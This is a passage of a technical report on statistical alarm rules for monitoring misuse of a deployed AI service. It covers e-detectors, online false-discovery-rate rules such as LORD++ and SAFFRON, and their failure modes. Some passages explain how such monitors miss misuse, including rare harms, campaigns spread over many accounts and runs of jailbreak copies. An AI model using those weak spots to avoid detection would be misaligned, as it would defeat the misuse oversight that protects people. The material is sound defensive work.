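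This result matters little for the worked deployment as a whole, because the proof assumes a world without misuse. It matters more for a monitor that covers a narrow harm or a small group of customers, where months may pass with nothing to find. The first alarm from such a monitor is quite likely to be false however long the wait was, and whoever receives it should know that.

### Error over patience

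Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise, which is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. They call the expected monitoring time "patience" and define error over patience (EOP) as

EOP = the largest possible value of (error when monitoring stops) / (expected time until monitoring stops)

The error can be the false discovery rate, the chance of any false alarm, or the expected number of false alarms. The largest possible error is the worst case over every pattern of changes and every stopping rule with a finite expected duration. The bound therefore holds whether a user stops at the first alarm, at the fifth, or when the reviewers run out of time.

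Suppose a company wants an FDR of at most 0.1 in any report, and expects to monitor for 365 days before making one. It needs an EOP level of

α = 0.1 / 365 ≈ 0.00027 per day

The level also implies a minimum ARL. If nothing is wrong and the company reports at the first alarm, the FDR is one, so one divided by the expected wait can be at most α. The wait must average at least 1/α, or 3,650 days. A company with a finite ARL can therefore have a useful limit on the FDR, but only for reports that come well before the ARL has passed. The limit is 0.8% after an expected 30 days, 10% after a year, and 100% after ten years.

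The level also constrains later reports. Suppose a reviewer waits until the system has flagged five accounts at once, and at most two accounts are ever compromised. At least three of the five flags are false, so the expected wait is at least three-fifths of 3,650 days, or 2,190 days.

The company could start each year with a new 10% allowance. But if nothing were ever wrong and the years were independent, it could have as much as a 65% chance of at least one false report over ten years. Error over patience suits an investigation or reporting period with a planned end. It doesn't limit the share of reports that are false over an indefinite lifetime, which the online FDR rules in the next section aim to do.

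### E-values and e-detectors

Dandapanthula and Ramdas measure evidence with e-values to keep error over patience below a chosen level. An e-value is a nonnegative number that averages at most one when the account is innocent. It is like the payout from a one-dollar bet that the account is guilty. If the account is innocent, the bet makes no profit on average, so a large payout is good evidence of guilt. The chance that an innocent account produces an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the average above one.

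An e-process extends the bet over time. Its value changes as data arrive, but its average is at most one no matter when the user decides to stop. The user can therefore safely check the evidence every day and stop when it seems strong, which is not true with an ordinary p-value.

An e-detector adds a fresh dollar at every step. When nothing is wrong, its average value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of steps so far. One way to build it is the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion

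M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) × L_t

where L_t is an evidence factor that averages at most one, whatever happened earlier, as long as nothing has changed. In the example of the stolen account, L_t is f₁(x_t)/f₀(x_t), the same ratio whose logarithm CUSUM adds up. On the six days in the table, the detector takes the values 0.8, 0.5, 3.7, 7.0, 24.0 and 50.3. A threshold of 20 would raise the alarm on day 5.

The definition of an e-detector gives a lower bound on the ARL. If an alarm is raised when the detector reaches b, the detector's value at that moment is at least b. By definition, its expected value at that moment is at most the expected wait, so the expected wait is at least b. By a similar argument, the chance of a false alarm by step t is at most t/b, which rules out the lottery. Ramdas also proved a converse, that an alarm rule is equivalent to some e-detector with threshold b if, for every stopping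 time, the chance of a false alarm by then is at most the stopping time's expected value divided by b.

Ramdas measures the steps by exposure, such as the number of samples taken, instead of by days. An AI company could similarly add to the allowance with each interaction. An agent that makes thousands of calls would then build up its allowance faster than an account that sends one message a week.

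The difference between an e-process and an e-detector explains why FDR control conflicts with quickly detecting changes that begin late. An e-process splits one dollar among all the days on which a change might begin. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give a schedule that puts half of it on day 1, a sixth on day 2, and 1/(j(j + 1)) on day j. The bet on a theft that begins on day 1,000 is therefore about a millionth of a dollar. At the example's evidence rate, a bet that small takes about 28 days longer than a full dollar to reach the same value. An e-detector puts a full dollar on every day, so it catches a late theft as fast as an early one, but its average value grows as long as monitoring continues.

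### From evidence to a list of accounts

With K accounts there are K e-detectors, and the company must decide which accounts to flag. The e-d-BH procedure adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg method to e-detectors. It sorts the K values from largest to smallest, finds the largest r for which the r-th value is at least

K / (α × r)

and flags the top r accounts. The more accounts have strong evidence against them, the less each of them needs.

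If the procedure flags N accounts, each has a detector value of at least K/(αN). An innocent account on the list makes up a share 1/N of it, which is therefore at most α/K times the account's detector value. Adding up these shares over all the innocent accounts, whose detectors each average at most the expected monitoring time, gives an FDR of at most α times that time. The accounts need not be independent, as long as each detector stays valid for someone who can see the data from all of them.

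With a million accounts and a level of 0.1/365 per day, the procedure flags a single account on its own only when its detector value reaches 3.65 billion. If 1,000 accounts have strong evidence, each needs 3.65 million. In the stolen-account example, reaching these values takes very roughly 44 days for a lone theft and 30 days for one of a thousand thefts. Both are long times to leave an account with a thief, though real misuse scores may well be far more informative than the example's, which would shorten the wait.

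Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested e-d-BH on 100 simulated streams over 400 observations, with a target FDR of 5% and a report at the first alarm. When no stream changed, e-d-BH had an FDR of 2.7%, compared with 91% for the method of Gandy and Lau, which controls the FDR at each fixed time. When half the streams changed at observation 101, the FDRs were 0.3% and 62%, respectively. A version of Gandy and Lau's method that corrects for the length of monitoring also kept the FDR below 1% in that setting, but its first report came about 38 observations after the change, compared with about 29 for e-d-BH.

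The protection slows detection. When 50 streams had changed, e-d-BH needed about 77 observations to identify 80% of them, compared with 68 for the unadjusted separate charts. When 10 had changed, the gap was wider, with e-d-BH needing 85 observations and the separate charts 61.

The guarantee covers only the list of accounts flagged at the time of the report, and an account can drop off the list if later evidence clears it. It also assumes that each stream changes at most once. Account closures are permanent, and Dandapanthula and Ramdas say that extending the guarantee to permanent removals or repeated changes would require accounting for errors that accumulate over successive decisions. A company could use their procedure to decide which accounts a reviewer should look at today, but not to limit the share of wrongful closures over a year.

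### Lasting changes and single requests

All these methods look for a change that lasts, as some misuse does. A thief who takes over an account keeps using it, and an organised group may send harmful requests for weeks. The AI system itself can also change for the worse. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes change detection for deployed language models, with a score computed from each interaction and an alarm when the scores depart persistently from their usual pattern. The targets are shifts in properties such as calibration, hallucination rates and refusal behaviour, which the paper distinguishes from isolated errors. This kind of monitoring should also detect a model update that makes a misuse classifier raise twice as many alarms.

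However, much misuse is a single request or a few requests within an hour. In the bell-curve model of the worked deployment, an average misuse interaction adds about 10.5 to a CUSUM total, and an average benign interaction subtracts the same amount. When a harmful request comes among ordinary ones, they cancel almost all of what it added before the next harmful request arrives. The system catches such a request only if its own score is high enough to cross the threshold, so CUSUM works much like a fixed threshold.

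A thief who mixes misuse with ordinary requests is a more promising target. If one interaction in ten is misuse after the theft, the designer can make f₁ a mixture of nine parts benign scores and one part misuse scores. A benign interaction then subtracts only about 0.1 from the total, while an average misuse interaction still adds about 8. The total therefore falls only slightly between harmful requests, but the designer has to guess how often those requests come.

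Statisticians have a separate literature on changes that end. Sokolov, Spivak and Tartakovsky (2023), in *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration*, distinguish changes that are worth detecting even after they stop, such as pollution, from those for which a late alarm is worthless, such as an attack that has already hit its target. In the second case, they count a late alarm as a miss. AI misuse can be of either kind, depending on the action taken in response to the alarm. Once the model has given someone dangerous instructions, it is too late to refuse, but investigating the account may still prevent the next request.

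For attacks of the urgent kind, Sokolov and colleagues argue that the ARL and the average delay are the wrong measures. They propose to maximise the chance of detecting a change within a set window, subject to a limit on false alarms within a window of m observations:

chance of a false alarm in the next m observations, given none so far ≤ α

The limit has to hold from every starting point, so a rule cannot meet it by postponing false alarms. It implies an ARL of at least 1 + m × (1/α − 1). A limit of 5% in any 30 days implies an ARL of at least 571 days. An ARL of 571 days does not imply the limit, because a rule could stay silent for 571 days and then raise a false alarm almost immediately. A limit per window is easier to plan around than an ARL, because a review team has to staff particular weeks rather than an average over years.

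The best rule then depends on what the designer knows about the length of an attack. If the designer knows nothing, the approach gives CUSUM again. If an attack lasts at most M observations, the designer can restrict CUSUM to the latest M. If it lasts exactly M, the rule sums the evidence from the latest M and compares the total with a threshold. For a burst of about twenty requests, a moving sum over twenty interactions should catch weak evidence that no single score would reveal. When M is one, the moving-sum rule is a fixed threshold on each interaction.

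Sokolov and colleagues average the chance of detection over the possible durations of a change instead of designing for the worst one. A change that lasts for a single observation is the hardest to detect, so it would dominate a worst-case analysis. But misuse is often a single request, so a company can't rely on the average alone. To stop such requests, it still needs a threshold on individual interactions, whatever it adds at the account level.

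A campaign can combine brief and lasting misuse. If a group spreads its requests over a thousand accounts and uses each once, no account shows a lasting change, but the service as a whole does. A pooled statistic like the one in Li's first stage could reveal the campaign within days, but it would not identify the accounts. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show that, for independent streams, identifying a particular stream requires enough evidence from that stream, however strong the evidence from the others. Reviewers would therefore know that a campaign was under way but have only one request from each account as evidence.

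## Global false discovery rate as a lifetime alarm budget

An online FDR rule is designed to keep the share of alarms that are false below a target over the whole life of a service, even if the length of that life is unknown. "Online" means that interactions arrive one at a time and each is tested before the next is available. The rule raises an alarm when an interaction's p-value is at or below a threshold that changes over time. Each test uses part of a budget, and under most of these rules each alarm adds to it.

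### Alpha-spending

The simplest online rule, alpha-spending, only ever uses its budget up. Let α be the target and α_t the threshold for interaction t. The company fixes all the thresholds in advance so that

α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … ≤ α

This keeps both the chance of any false alarm and the false discovery rate (FDR) at or below α, as does the Bonferroni correction, which is alpha-spending with equal thresholds and a number of tests known in advance.

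An endless stream needs thresholds that shrink over time. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (Javanmard and Montanari, 2018) gives the example of halving the threshold at every step. With α = 0.1, the threshold would start at 0.05 and fall below one in ten billion by the thirtieth interaction. Slower schedules only delay this drop. If the worked deployment used the slowly falling schedule described below, its threshold would be about 1.8 in 100 billion at the end of the first day, and the classifier would then catch about 2% of misuse in the bell-curve model.

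Alpha-spending has the advantage that its guarantee holds however the interactions depend on each other. But *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) points out that the chance of detecting anything tends to zero as the stream goes on.

### Alpha-investing

*Alpha-Investing* (Foster and Stine, 2008) describes a rule whose budget increases after each alarm. Suppose the rule starts with a budget of 0.1 and tests an interaction at a threshold of 0.01. If there is no alarm, the budget falls by 0.01/0.99, to about 0.09. If there is an alarm, it rises by 0.1, to 0.2.

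The reward makes sense because the target limits the share of alarms that may be false. If that limit is a tenth, each new alarm allows another tenth of a false alarm. A rule that keeps detecting misuse can therefore keep testing indefinitely without its threshold falling to zero.

The user decides how fast to spend the budget. One policy that Foster and Stine proposed is to divide the current budget by one plus the number of tests since the last alarm and spend that amount on the next test. Spending is therefore heavy just after an alarm, which helps when misuse comes in bursts.

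Foster and Stine proved a limit on the marginal FDR, a measure related to the FDR. Javanmard and Montanari later proved a limit on the FDR itself for a broad family of such rules, including their own, LORD (levels based on recent discovery). Their proof required the starting budget and the reward per alarm to add up to no more than α, so a company that started with half of α could earn at most the other half at each alarm. Ramdas, Yang and colleagues (2017) showed in *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* that only the first reward has to be reduced, and every later alarm can earn the full α. They called the improved rule LORD++.

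### The LORD++ threshold

LORD++ needs a starting budget W₀, which is at most α, and a schedule of positive numbers γ_1, γ_2, γ_3 and so on that never increase and add up to at most one. If τ_k is the step at which the k-th alarm occurred, the threshold for interaction t is

α_t = W₀ × γ_t + (α − W₀) × γ_(t−τ₁) + α × [γ_(t−τ₂) + γ_(t−τ₃) + …]

counting only alarms before t. Each term is a payment from a separate pot. The starting pot holds W₀, the first alarm opens a pot of α − W₀, and every later alarm opens a pot of α. All of them pay out on the same schedule, a fraction γ_1 on the first interaction after the pot opens, γ_2 on the next, and so on. The threshold is the sum of what all the open pots pay at that step.

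Ramdas and colleagues suggest W₀ = α/2 and the schedule

γ_j = 0.0722 × log(max(j, 2)) / (j × e^√(log j))

which Javanmard and Montanari had derived for testing whether the mean of a bell curve is zero. The first fraction is 0.0722 × log 2, or about 0.05. With a target of 0.1 the starting pot holds 0.05, so the first threshold is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. (Javanmard and Montanari print the constant as 0.0772, which would make it 0.0027. With either constant the schedule adds up to slightly less than one, so the guarantee is safe.)

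Here is how the threshold moves if the first two alarms come at steps 100 and 200:

| Step | What has happened | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitoring starts | 0.0025 |
| 2 | No alarm yet | 0.00054 |
| 10 | No alarm yet | 0.00018 |
| 100 | First alarm occurs at this step | 0.000019 |
| 101 | First alarm has opened a pot of 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 200 | Second alarm occurs at this step | 0.000029 |
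| 201 | Second alarm has opened a pot of 0.1 | 0.0050 |
| 300 | No further alarm | 0.000055 |

The first alarm adds about 0.0025 to the next threshold, and a later alarm adds about 0.0050. The increase falls to less than a quarter of that size at the second threshold after the alarm. Each alarm still adds a small amount to every threshold after that, and these amounts build up as alarms accumulate.

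### Why the false share stays below the target

No pot can pay out more than it holds. After R alarms, the pots opened so far hold W₀ + (α − W₀) + α × (R − 1), which is α × R. Before any alarm there is only the starting pot, which holds at most α. So at every moment

(α_1 + α_2 + … + α_T) / max(R, 1) ≤ α

This also explains why the first reward is smaller. The denominator is one both before and after the first alarm, so that alarm doesn't increase the total budget, and the first two pots have to share a single α.

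A benign interaction at step t raises an alarm with probability at most the threshold α_t, so the expected number of false alarms is at most the sum of the thresholds. After 50 alarms at a target of 0.1, that sum is no more than 5. It can overestimate the expected number because it includes thresholds applied to misuse, which can't produce false alarms.

One gap remains, because the FDR is the expected value of a ratio and the two halves of the ratio affect each other. A false alarm raises the number of false alarms and the total number of alarms, and it also loosens later thresholds, which may bring more alarms still. Ramdas and colleagues close the gap by imagining a replay of the stream in which one benign interaction has its p-value set to zero, so that it is certain to raise an alarm. If that interaction raised an alarm in the real stream too, the replay is identical to it. The replay's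 total number of alarms doesn't depend on the interaction's real p-value, so one can treat the chance of a false alarm and the total separately. And since an extra alarm never lowers a later threshold, the replay has at least as many alarms as the real stream. Together these facts give

expected value of (false alarm at t) / max(R, 1) ≤ expected value of α_t / max(R, 1)

Adding this up over all the benign interactions gives an FDR of at most α at every fixed time.

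The guarantee holds even for a service with no misuse. Until the first alarm, LORD++ draws only on its starting budget, W₀, so the chance that it ever raises an alarm on such a service is at most W₀, or 5% here. LORD++ therefore has an infinite ARL, which is why the theorem of Dandapanthula and Ramdas doesn't rule out its guarantee.

### False alarms earn budget too

The formula doesn't depend on whether an alarm was correct. LORD++ never receives this information, and its proof doesn't require it, because false alarms also count in the denominator of the false discovery rate. If reviewers find that all 50 alarms they read were mistakes, those alarms have still opened pots worth almost 5 in total.

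With accurate p-values, this does not cause runaway false alarms. A false alarm adds at most 0.1 to the budget, which allows at most 0.1 further false alarms on average. Those in turn allow at most 0.01 more, and so on, for a total of at most about 0.11 further false alarms.

The chain depends on how accurate the p-values are, though. If benign interactions cross the threshold ten times as often as their p-values imply, each false alarm can loosen the threshold enough to produce one more, and a run of false alarms can sustain itself. A fixed threshold with the same calibration error would raise ten times as many false alarms as planned, but it would not loosen in response to them.

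An obvious improvement is to use the reviewers' findings. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) develops a version of alpha-investing that adjusts its thresholds once the truth about earlier decisions is known, immediately or after a delay. This is closer to how a misuse team works, and a company that already reviews its alarms would probably want to start from a rule of this kind.

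### FDR and marginal FDR

With V for the number of false alarms and R for all alarms, the marginal FDR is

mFDR = (expected value of V) / (expected value of max(R, 1))

The FDR averages the false share of alarms over possible histories, whereas the mFDR divides the average number of false alarms by the average number of alarms. The results can differ greatly. For example, a monitor for one rare harm might raise a single false alarm in nine months out of ten, then uncover a campaign in the tenth and raise 991 alarms, all correct. For a randomly chosen month, the FDR is 90%. The expected number of false alarms is 0.9 and the expected number of alarms is 100, so the mFDR is 0.9%.

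Javanmard and Montanari object that the mFDR doesn't describe any single run of the monitor. For someone who receives one monthly report and wants to know how far to trust it, 0.9% is badly misleading. Robertson and colleagues treat the FDR as the default and the mFDR as a practical substitute where nobody can prove FDR control.

The choice between the FDR and the mFDR matters much less for the worked deployment. When a service raises hundreds of alarms a day, the monthly total varies little relative to its size, so the two measures nearly agree. According to *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020), rules such as LORD guarantee control of the FDR only at times fixed in advance, but guarantee control of the mFDR even at a stopping time that depends on the data. The mFDR guarantee therefore covers a review that someone calls because alarms have just spiked, while the FDR guarantee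 covers only scheduled reviews such as a quarterly report.

Both measures are averages, so an individual deployment can do much worse. Javanmard and Montanari simulated alpha-investing on streams of 1,000 tests, the first 100 of which had something to find. The FDR stayed below the 5% target, but in 13% of runs more than 15% of the alarms were false. They also designed rules that limit the chance of such a run. In their version of LORD for a 15% ceiling, the thresholds of all tests that end without an alarm can add up to only about 0.053, after which the rule never raises another alarm. Correct alarms don't raise this limit, so the rule is useless for a service meant to run for years. *Dynamic Algorithms* offers a replacement, SupLORD, that limits the chance of a bad run without permanently stopping alarms.

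### What the guarantee assumes about traffic

The p-values have to be valid, meaning that a benign interaction has a p-value of x or less with probability at most x. Robertson and colleagues note that if the true probability exceeds x by a factor of at most 1 + ε, the FDR limit becomes α(1 + ε), so small violations do limited harm. But at a threshold of one in a million, a company could easily underestimate the probability by a factor of three, and a 10% target would then guarantee only that the FDR is at most 30%. A later section covers how to calibrate p-values this accurately for live traffic.

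The FDR proof also requires benign p-values to be independent of each other and of the misuse. Traffic regularly breaks this assumption. Someone whose harmless question about pesticides is refused may well rephrase it and try again, and the new wording will probably score high too. LORD++ sets its loosest threshold right after an alarm, which is when a second false alarm is most likely.

The mFDR guarantee needs a weaker assumption. It allows dependence as long as a benign interaction's chance of crossing the threshold stays at or below α_t whatever alarms came before. The retried question violates that too. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) extends the FDR guarantee to some streams in which nearby p-values tend to rise and fall together, as they would for a retried question. Javanmard and Montanari give a modified LORD that tolerates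 any dependence, but it discounts its budget by the number of tests since launch instead of since the last alarm, so its thresholds are much lower late in a deployment.

LORD++ tests interactions in order, and each decision is immediate and final. That suits a refusal, which has to happen while the model is replying. But if a reply in the worked deployment takes ten seconds, more than 11,000 others start before the decision on the first is complete, and the standard formula needs that decision to set their thresholds. *ADDIS* (Tian and Ramdas, 2019) solves this problem for its own online rule by extending it to overlapping tests.

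Lastly, the threshold may depend on the past only through which interactions raised alarms. If an engineer notices a cluster of near misses and loosens the threshold by hand, the proof no longer applies. The FDR proof also requires that extra alarms never lower a later threshold, so it doesn't cover a manager who tightens the threshold because reviewers are swamped, which is probably the most natural thing for an overloaded team to do. The weaker limit on the mFDR still holds after such tightening, as long as the thresholds add up to no more than α times the number of alarms and the manager has looked only at past alarms.

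Ramdas and colleagues let the user draw on other knowledge by multiplying an interaction's threshold by a weight, chosen before seeing its p-value, that reflects how likely misuse seemed. A company might give more weight to an account with earlier alarms. A test at double the threshold must use twice as much of the budget for an alarm to earn the full reward. A second kind of weight makes some false alarms count for more than others, so that wrongly blocking a hospital could use up more of the budget than wrongly blocking a request for a joke. The guarantee then covers the weighted share of false alarms.

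### SAFFRON and ADDIS

LORD++ charges the budget for every test as if the interaction were benign. When a large part of the stream is not benign, this overcharges heavily. Ramdas, Zrnic and colleagues (2018), in *SAFFRON*, replace the sum of thresholds with an estimate of the part spent on benign items:

sum of α_j × (1 if the p-value is above λ, otherwise 0) / (1 − λ)

With the default of λ = 1/2, a test uses twice its threshold from the alarm budget if the p-value is above one half and nothing if it is below. A benign p-value is equally likely to fall on either side, so testing benign traffic uses, on average, exactly the test's threshold. Misuse seldom has a p-value above one half, so testing it uses almost none of the budget.

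In simulations with 1,000 tests, SAFFRON detected far more than LORD++ when many of the items were real findings, and about as much when few were. The worked deployment is an extreme case of few real findings, since only one interaction in 100,000 is misuse. If misuse arrives at random times, LORD++ overestimates the number of false alarms by about 0.001%, and even a perfect estimate could improve on it by no more than that. *e-GAI* (2025) rebuilds both rules on e-values, but misuse is just as rare under the new rules, so a better estimate would still help very little.

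ADDIS corrects a different kind of waste, which arises when benign p-values are conservative, meaning closer to one than they need to be. This happens in product experiments when the new version of a page is worse than the old one, so the data point away from an improvement. SAFFRON then deducts too much from the alarm budget because too many p-values lie above one half, and Tian and Ramdas found that it could do worse than LORD++. ADDIS ignores every p-value above a cutoff, by default one half, and rescales the rest. In their simulations, it beat both older rules when benign p-values were conservative and lost almost nothing when they were not.

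If a company calibrates on a representative sample of its benign traffic, the p-values of benign requests are spread evenly between zero and one, and ADDIS has little to correct. ADDIS could help a company that calibrated on deliberately difficult material, such as harmless questions from working toxicologists. Ordinary requests about recipes or spreadsheets would then have p-values near one, and LORD++ would waste budget on them. But ADDIS would mostly recover what the company had lost by choosing that sample. It would not make the classifier better at telling misuse from benign traffic.

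## What happens to the budget when misuse is rare

LORD++ loosens its threshold after each alarm and tightens it between alarms, so it needs regular alarms to keep working. In the worked deployment, only one interaction in 100,000 is misuse. With so little misuse to detect, the threshold can become so strict that the rule never raises another alarm, which statisticians call alpha-death.

### How fast the threshold falls

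Suppose LORD++ starts with a target of 0.1 and a budget of 0.05, and has not yet raised an alarm. The table gives its threshold at several points after launch. The last column gives the share of misuse the classifier would catch at that threshold, assuming the same two bell curves as before.

| Interactions since launch | Time since launch | Threshold | Misuse caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9 seconds | 0.0000018 | 48% |
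| 100,000 | 86 seconds | 1.4 in 100 million | 16% |
| 1 million | 14 minutes | 1.2 in a billion | 8% |
| 100 million | 1 day | 9 in a trillion | 1.6% |
| 36.5 billion | 1 year | 1.7 in 100 trillion | 0.13% |

The worked deployment would probably avoid alpha-death. A case of misuse arrives about every 86 seconds, and in this model LORD++ has a slightly better than even chance of catching at least one of the first six, which arrive within about nine minutes. The first alarm then adds to the alarm budget.

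A monitor for one rare harm would do much worse. If a case occurs once a month in the same traffic, the threshold is about 2.5 in 10 trillion when the first case arrives, and the classifier has about a 0.4% chance of catching it. A fixed threshold of 0.0005 would give a 90% chance of catching it but would raise about 1.5 million false alarms that month.

### Why a slower schedule does not help

The lifetime guarantee forces the threshold to fall, whatever schedule the company picks. Under the global null, where there is no misuse, a lifetime FDR limit of α also limits the chance of ever raising an alarm to α.

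Until the first alarm, the rule has no history to react to, so its thresholds are a list that the company could write down in advance. If the interactions are independent and their p-values are accurate, the chance of never raising an alarm is a product:

(1 − α_1) × (1 − α_2) × (1 − α_3) × … ≥ 1 − α

Taking logarithms gives

α_1 + α_2 + α_3 + … ≤ −log(1 − α)

For a target of 0.1, the right-hand side is about 0.105. An endless list of thresholds with a finite sum has to shrink towards zero. A rule that held its threshold at one in a million would use up the whole budget in about 105,000 interactions, which is 91 seconds of traffic. At one in a billion, the budget would last about 25 hours.

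In *A Regret Perspective on Online Multiple Testing*, Hao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe this as a trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. If a rule's threshold never drops below some positive level, its false alarms grow in proportion to the traffic. If its thresholds have a small finite sum and all the misuse comes in the second half of the stream, its missed cases grow in proportion to the traffic. They conclude that no deterministic rule based only on past data can avoid both kinds of growth in every possible stream.

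The first kind of growth may not matter much to a company, since the daily load stays the same. The result about missed cases also depends on the assumption that the detection rate is at most some constant times the threshold, which does not hold for bell curves. Between the first and third rows of the table, the threshold falls about 1,500-fold but the detection rate falls only sixfold, which is why the deployment in the worked example can recover from a slow start.

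### Where spending and earning balance

When misuse is rare but steady, the budget should settle at a level where each day's alarms add back as much as that day's tests use. The literature on these rules doesn't seem to calculate this level for traffic like the worked deployment's. The short calculation below estimates it roughly by treating the threshold as constant.

Call the settled threshold a. Testing 100 million interactions uses 100,000,000 × a of the budget each day, and this is also the expected number of false alarms, because nearly all the traffic is benign. Each alarm earns 0.1, whether it is correct or false. The two sides balance when

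100,000,000 × a = 0.1 × (correct alarms + 100,000,000 × a)

If the classifier still catches 900 cases a day, a is one in a million. The service then raises 900 correct alarms and 100 false ones, and those 1,000 alarms earn exactly the 100 that the day's tests use. In general, for rare misuse,

a = α/(1 − α) × base rate × detection rate

A fixed threshold at this level would have the same precision, 90%. In steady traffic, a company can therefore use the budget rule to find the right fixed threshold without knowing the base rate. This is useful because companies seldom know how much misuse they are missing.

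But the classifier was assumed to catch 900 cases at a threshold of 0.0005, which is 500 times looser. With the bell curves it would catch only 428 at one in a million. Those alarms can't pay for a threshold of one in a million, so the threshold falls, the classifier catches fewer cases, and the threshold falls again:

| Threshold | Correct alarms per day | Threshold those alarms can pay for |
|---|---|---|
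| 0.0000010 | 428 | 0.00000048 |
| 0.00000048 | 371 | 0.00000041 |
| 0.00000040 | 358 | 0.00000040 |

The process settles at about 358 correct alarms and 40 false ones a day. False alarms are still 10% of the total, but the service misses almost two-thirds of the misuse.

LORD++ itself would catch fewer than 358, because it uses its budget unevenly. With the default schedule, it uses more than a third of each allotment over the first 10,000 interactions after an alarm. Those interactions pass in under nine seconds, with only about a one in ten chance that any of them is misuse. Most of the budget goes to testing benign traffic at a needlessly loose threshold.

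Some classifiers have no balance point. With a target of 0.1 and this base rate, the detection rate has to be 900,000 times the false-positive rate. Suppose that one benign interaction in 100,000, perhaps from a novelist or a toxicologist, gets the same top score as real misuse. No p-value can then be lower than one in 100,000. The LORD++ threshold drops below that level within 200 interactions of launch. There is only about a 1% chance of an alarm before then, and if there isn't one, the rule never raises an alarm.

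With the same classifier, a fixed threshold at the top score could catch up to 1,000 cases a day, with about 1,000 false alarms. Many review teams would accept having half of their alarms be correct. The budget rule raises no alarms because no threshold on this classifier gives 90% precision. A company that saw no alarms might well conclude that it had no misuse, when it had set a precision target that its classifier could not meet.

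### When easy alarms pay for bad ones

A sudden run of correct alarms causes the opposite problem, which Ramdas and colleagues call piggybacking. An early run adds so much to the alarm budget that the rule later tests at loose thresholds and raises a string of false alarms. The FDR since launch can stay within its target throughout.

Suppose someone sends 10,000 copies of a well-known jailbreak in an hour, and the classifier catches them all. Those alarms add enough to the budget to allow about 1,000 false alarms. If a rule used half of that allowance the following day, roughly half of that day's alarms would be false, and the lifetime average would be of little use to a reviewer working then.

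How bad this gets depends on the schedule. With its default schedule, LORD++ would use about half of the 1,000 before the campaign ended and less than 100 over the next day. A schedule that saves more for later protects better against alpha-death but leaves more for piggybacking.

Ramdas and colleagues showed the effect on simulated streams of 2,000 tests. There was something to find in well over half of the first 1,000 tests, but in far fewer than half of the second 1,000. Soon after the change, the share of recent LORD++ alarms that were false rose sharply.

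### Forgetting old alarms

Both problems arise because the rule treats an alarm from three years ago like one from this morning. Ramdas and colleagues therefore proposed the decaying-memory FDR, which gives old alarms less weight. An alarm from k interactions ago counts as δ^k, where δ is a number slightly below one. If V_δ is the weighted number of false alarms and R_δ the weighted number of all alarms, then

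decaying-memory FDR = expected value of V_δ / max(R_δ, 1)

The memory lasts roughly 1/(1 − δ) interactions, after which an alarm has about 37% of its original weight. With δ = 0.99, that is 100 interactions. The deployment in the worked example would need δ = 0.99999999 for a memory of one day.

In the simulation, a version of LORD++ with δ = 0.99 removed most of the spike in false alarms and detected nearly as much misuse as standard LORD++. But it did nothing to prevent alpha-death. Each pot of budget shrinks with age and also releases a smaller share over time, so the threshold falls even faster after an alarm than it does in standard LORD++.

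Ramdas and colleagues suggested that the rule stop testing when its budget is nearly gone, wait for the old alarms to fade, and then start again from the beginning. They tried this on streams where 1% of tests had something to find. The rule stopped when its budget fell below 5% of the starting value and restarted when the weighted number of alarms fell below 0.1. After restarting, it made new discoveries, while the version without restarts made none after its budget ran out.

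This would be a strange way to run a misuse screen, because all traffic would pass unchecked during the wait. With a memory of one day, a single alarm takes about 2.3 days to fade to 0.1. Ramdas and colleagues also mention restarting on a fixed date, such as the start of each quarter, which avoids the wait. But without an alarm, the threshold would fall back to about one in a billion within 15 minutes of each restart.

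### A threshold with a floor

Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues (2021), in *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series*, objected that a rule which has stopped testing ignores even the most extreme p-values, and that nobody had proved that the FDR guarantee survives a restart. They found a way to keep testing. When no alarms occur, the weighted counts of false alarms and of all alarms both fade to zero, which leaves room for a small threshold that never has to fall. Their version of LORD uses

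α_t = α × η × max(γ_t, 1 − δ) + α × [δ^(t−τ₁) × γ_(t−τ₁) + δ^(t−τ₂) × γ_(t−τ₂) + …]

where γ is the payment schedule and τ₁, τ₂ and so on are the times of past alarms, as in LORD++. The constant η comes from a slightly different error measure, in which the denominator is R_δ + η instead of max(R_δ, 1). However long ago the last alarm was, the threshold never drops below

α × η × (1 − δ)

With a target of 0.1, η = 1 and a memory of one day, the floor is one in a billion, which allows about 0.1 expected false alarms a day. Rebjock and colleagues also give a version for the original denominator, where the floor is the starting budget times (1 − δ). With a starting budget of 0.05, this floor allows half as many expected false alarms.

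The floor is a fixed threshold that doesn't respond to the traffic. It keeps the rule working because it gives up control of the lifetime FDR, which the proof above showed to be incompatible with any such floor. In the bell-curve model, a threshold of one in a billion catches about 77 of the day's 1,000 cases, and those alarms then raise the threshold above the floor.

A shorter memory allows more false alarms. The floor allows 0.1 per memory length, so a one-hour memory allows 2.4 a day. If a company copied δ = 0.99 from the published experiments and applied it to each interaction, the memory would last less than a tenth of a second. The floor would be 0.001, twice the original fixed threshold, and the service would raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, more than 99% of all its alarms.

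The decaying-memory guarantee would still hold in that case. Most stretches of 100 interactions contain no alarm and so count as zero. The guarantee is useful for judging precision only if the memory is long enough to include many real alarms.

### What the experiments found

Rebjock and colleagues tested their rules on simulated data in which 0.01% to 90% of the points were anomalies. For each proportion, they generated 100 datasets of 20,000 points, drawing ordinary points from one bell curve and anomalies from a wider one with the same centre. The target was 0.1 and δ was 0.99.

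As anomalies became rarer, the older rules soon detected almost nothing. Their FDR was low only because they raised hardly any alarms. The rules with a floor kept detecting a substantial fraction of anomalies and kept the decaying-memory FDR under control, but their ordinary FDR rose. At the rarest setting, for example, a stream of 20,000 points has about two anomalies, and a floor of 0.001 (η = 1) would produce about 20 false alarms.

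The second test used the Server Machine Dataset, a public collection of measurements from computer servers. None of the rules, old or new, kept the ordinary FDR very close to its target, but all did better on the decaying-memory version. The new rules detected more than the old ones when the target was strict, and when Rebjock and colleagues compared rules at the same actual FDR.

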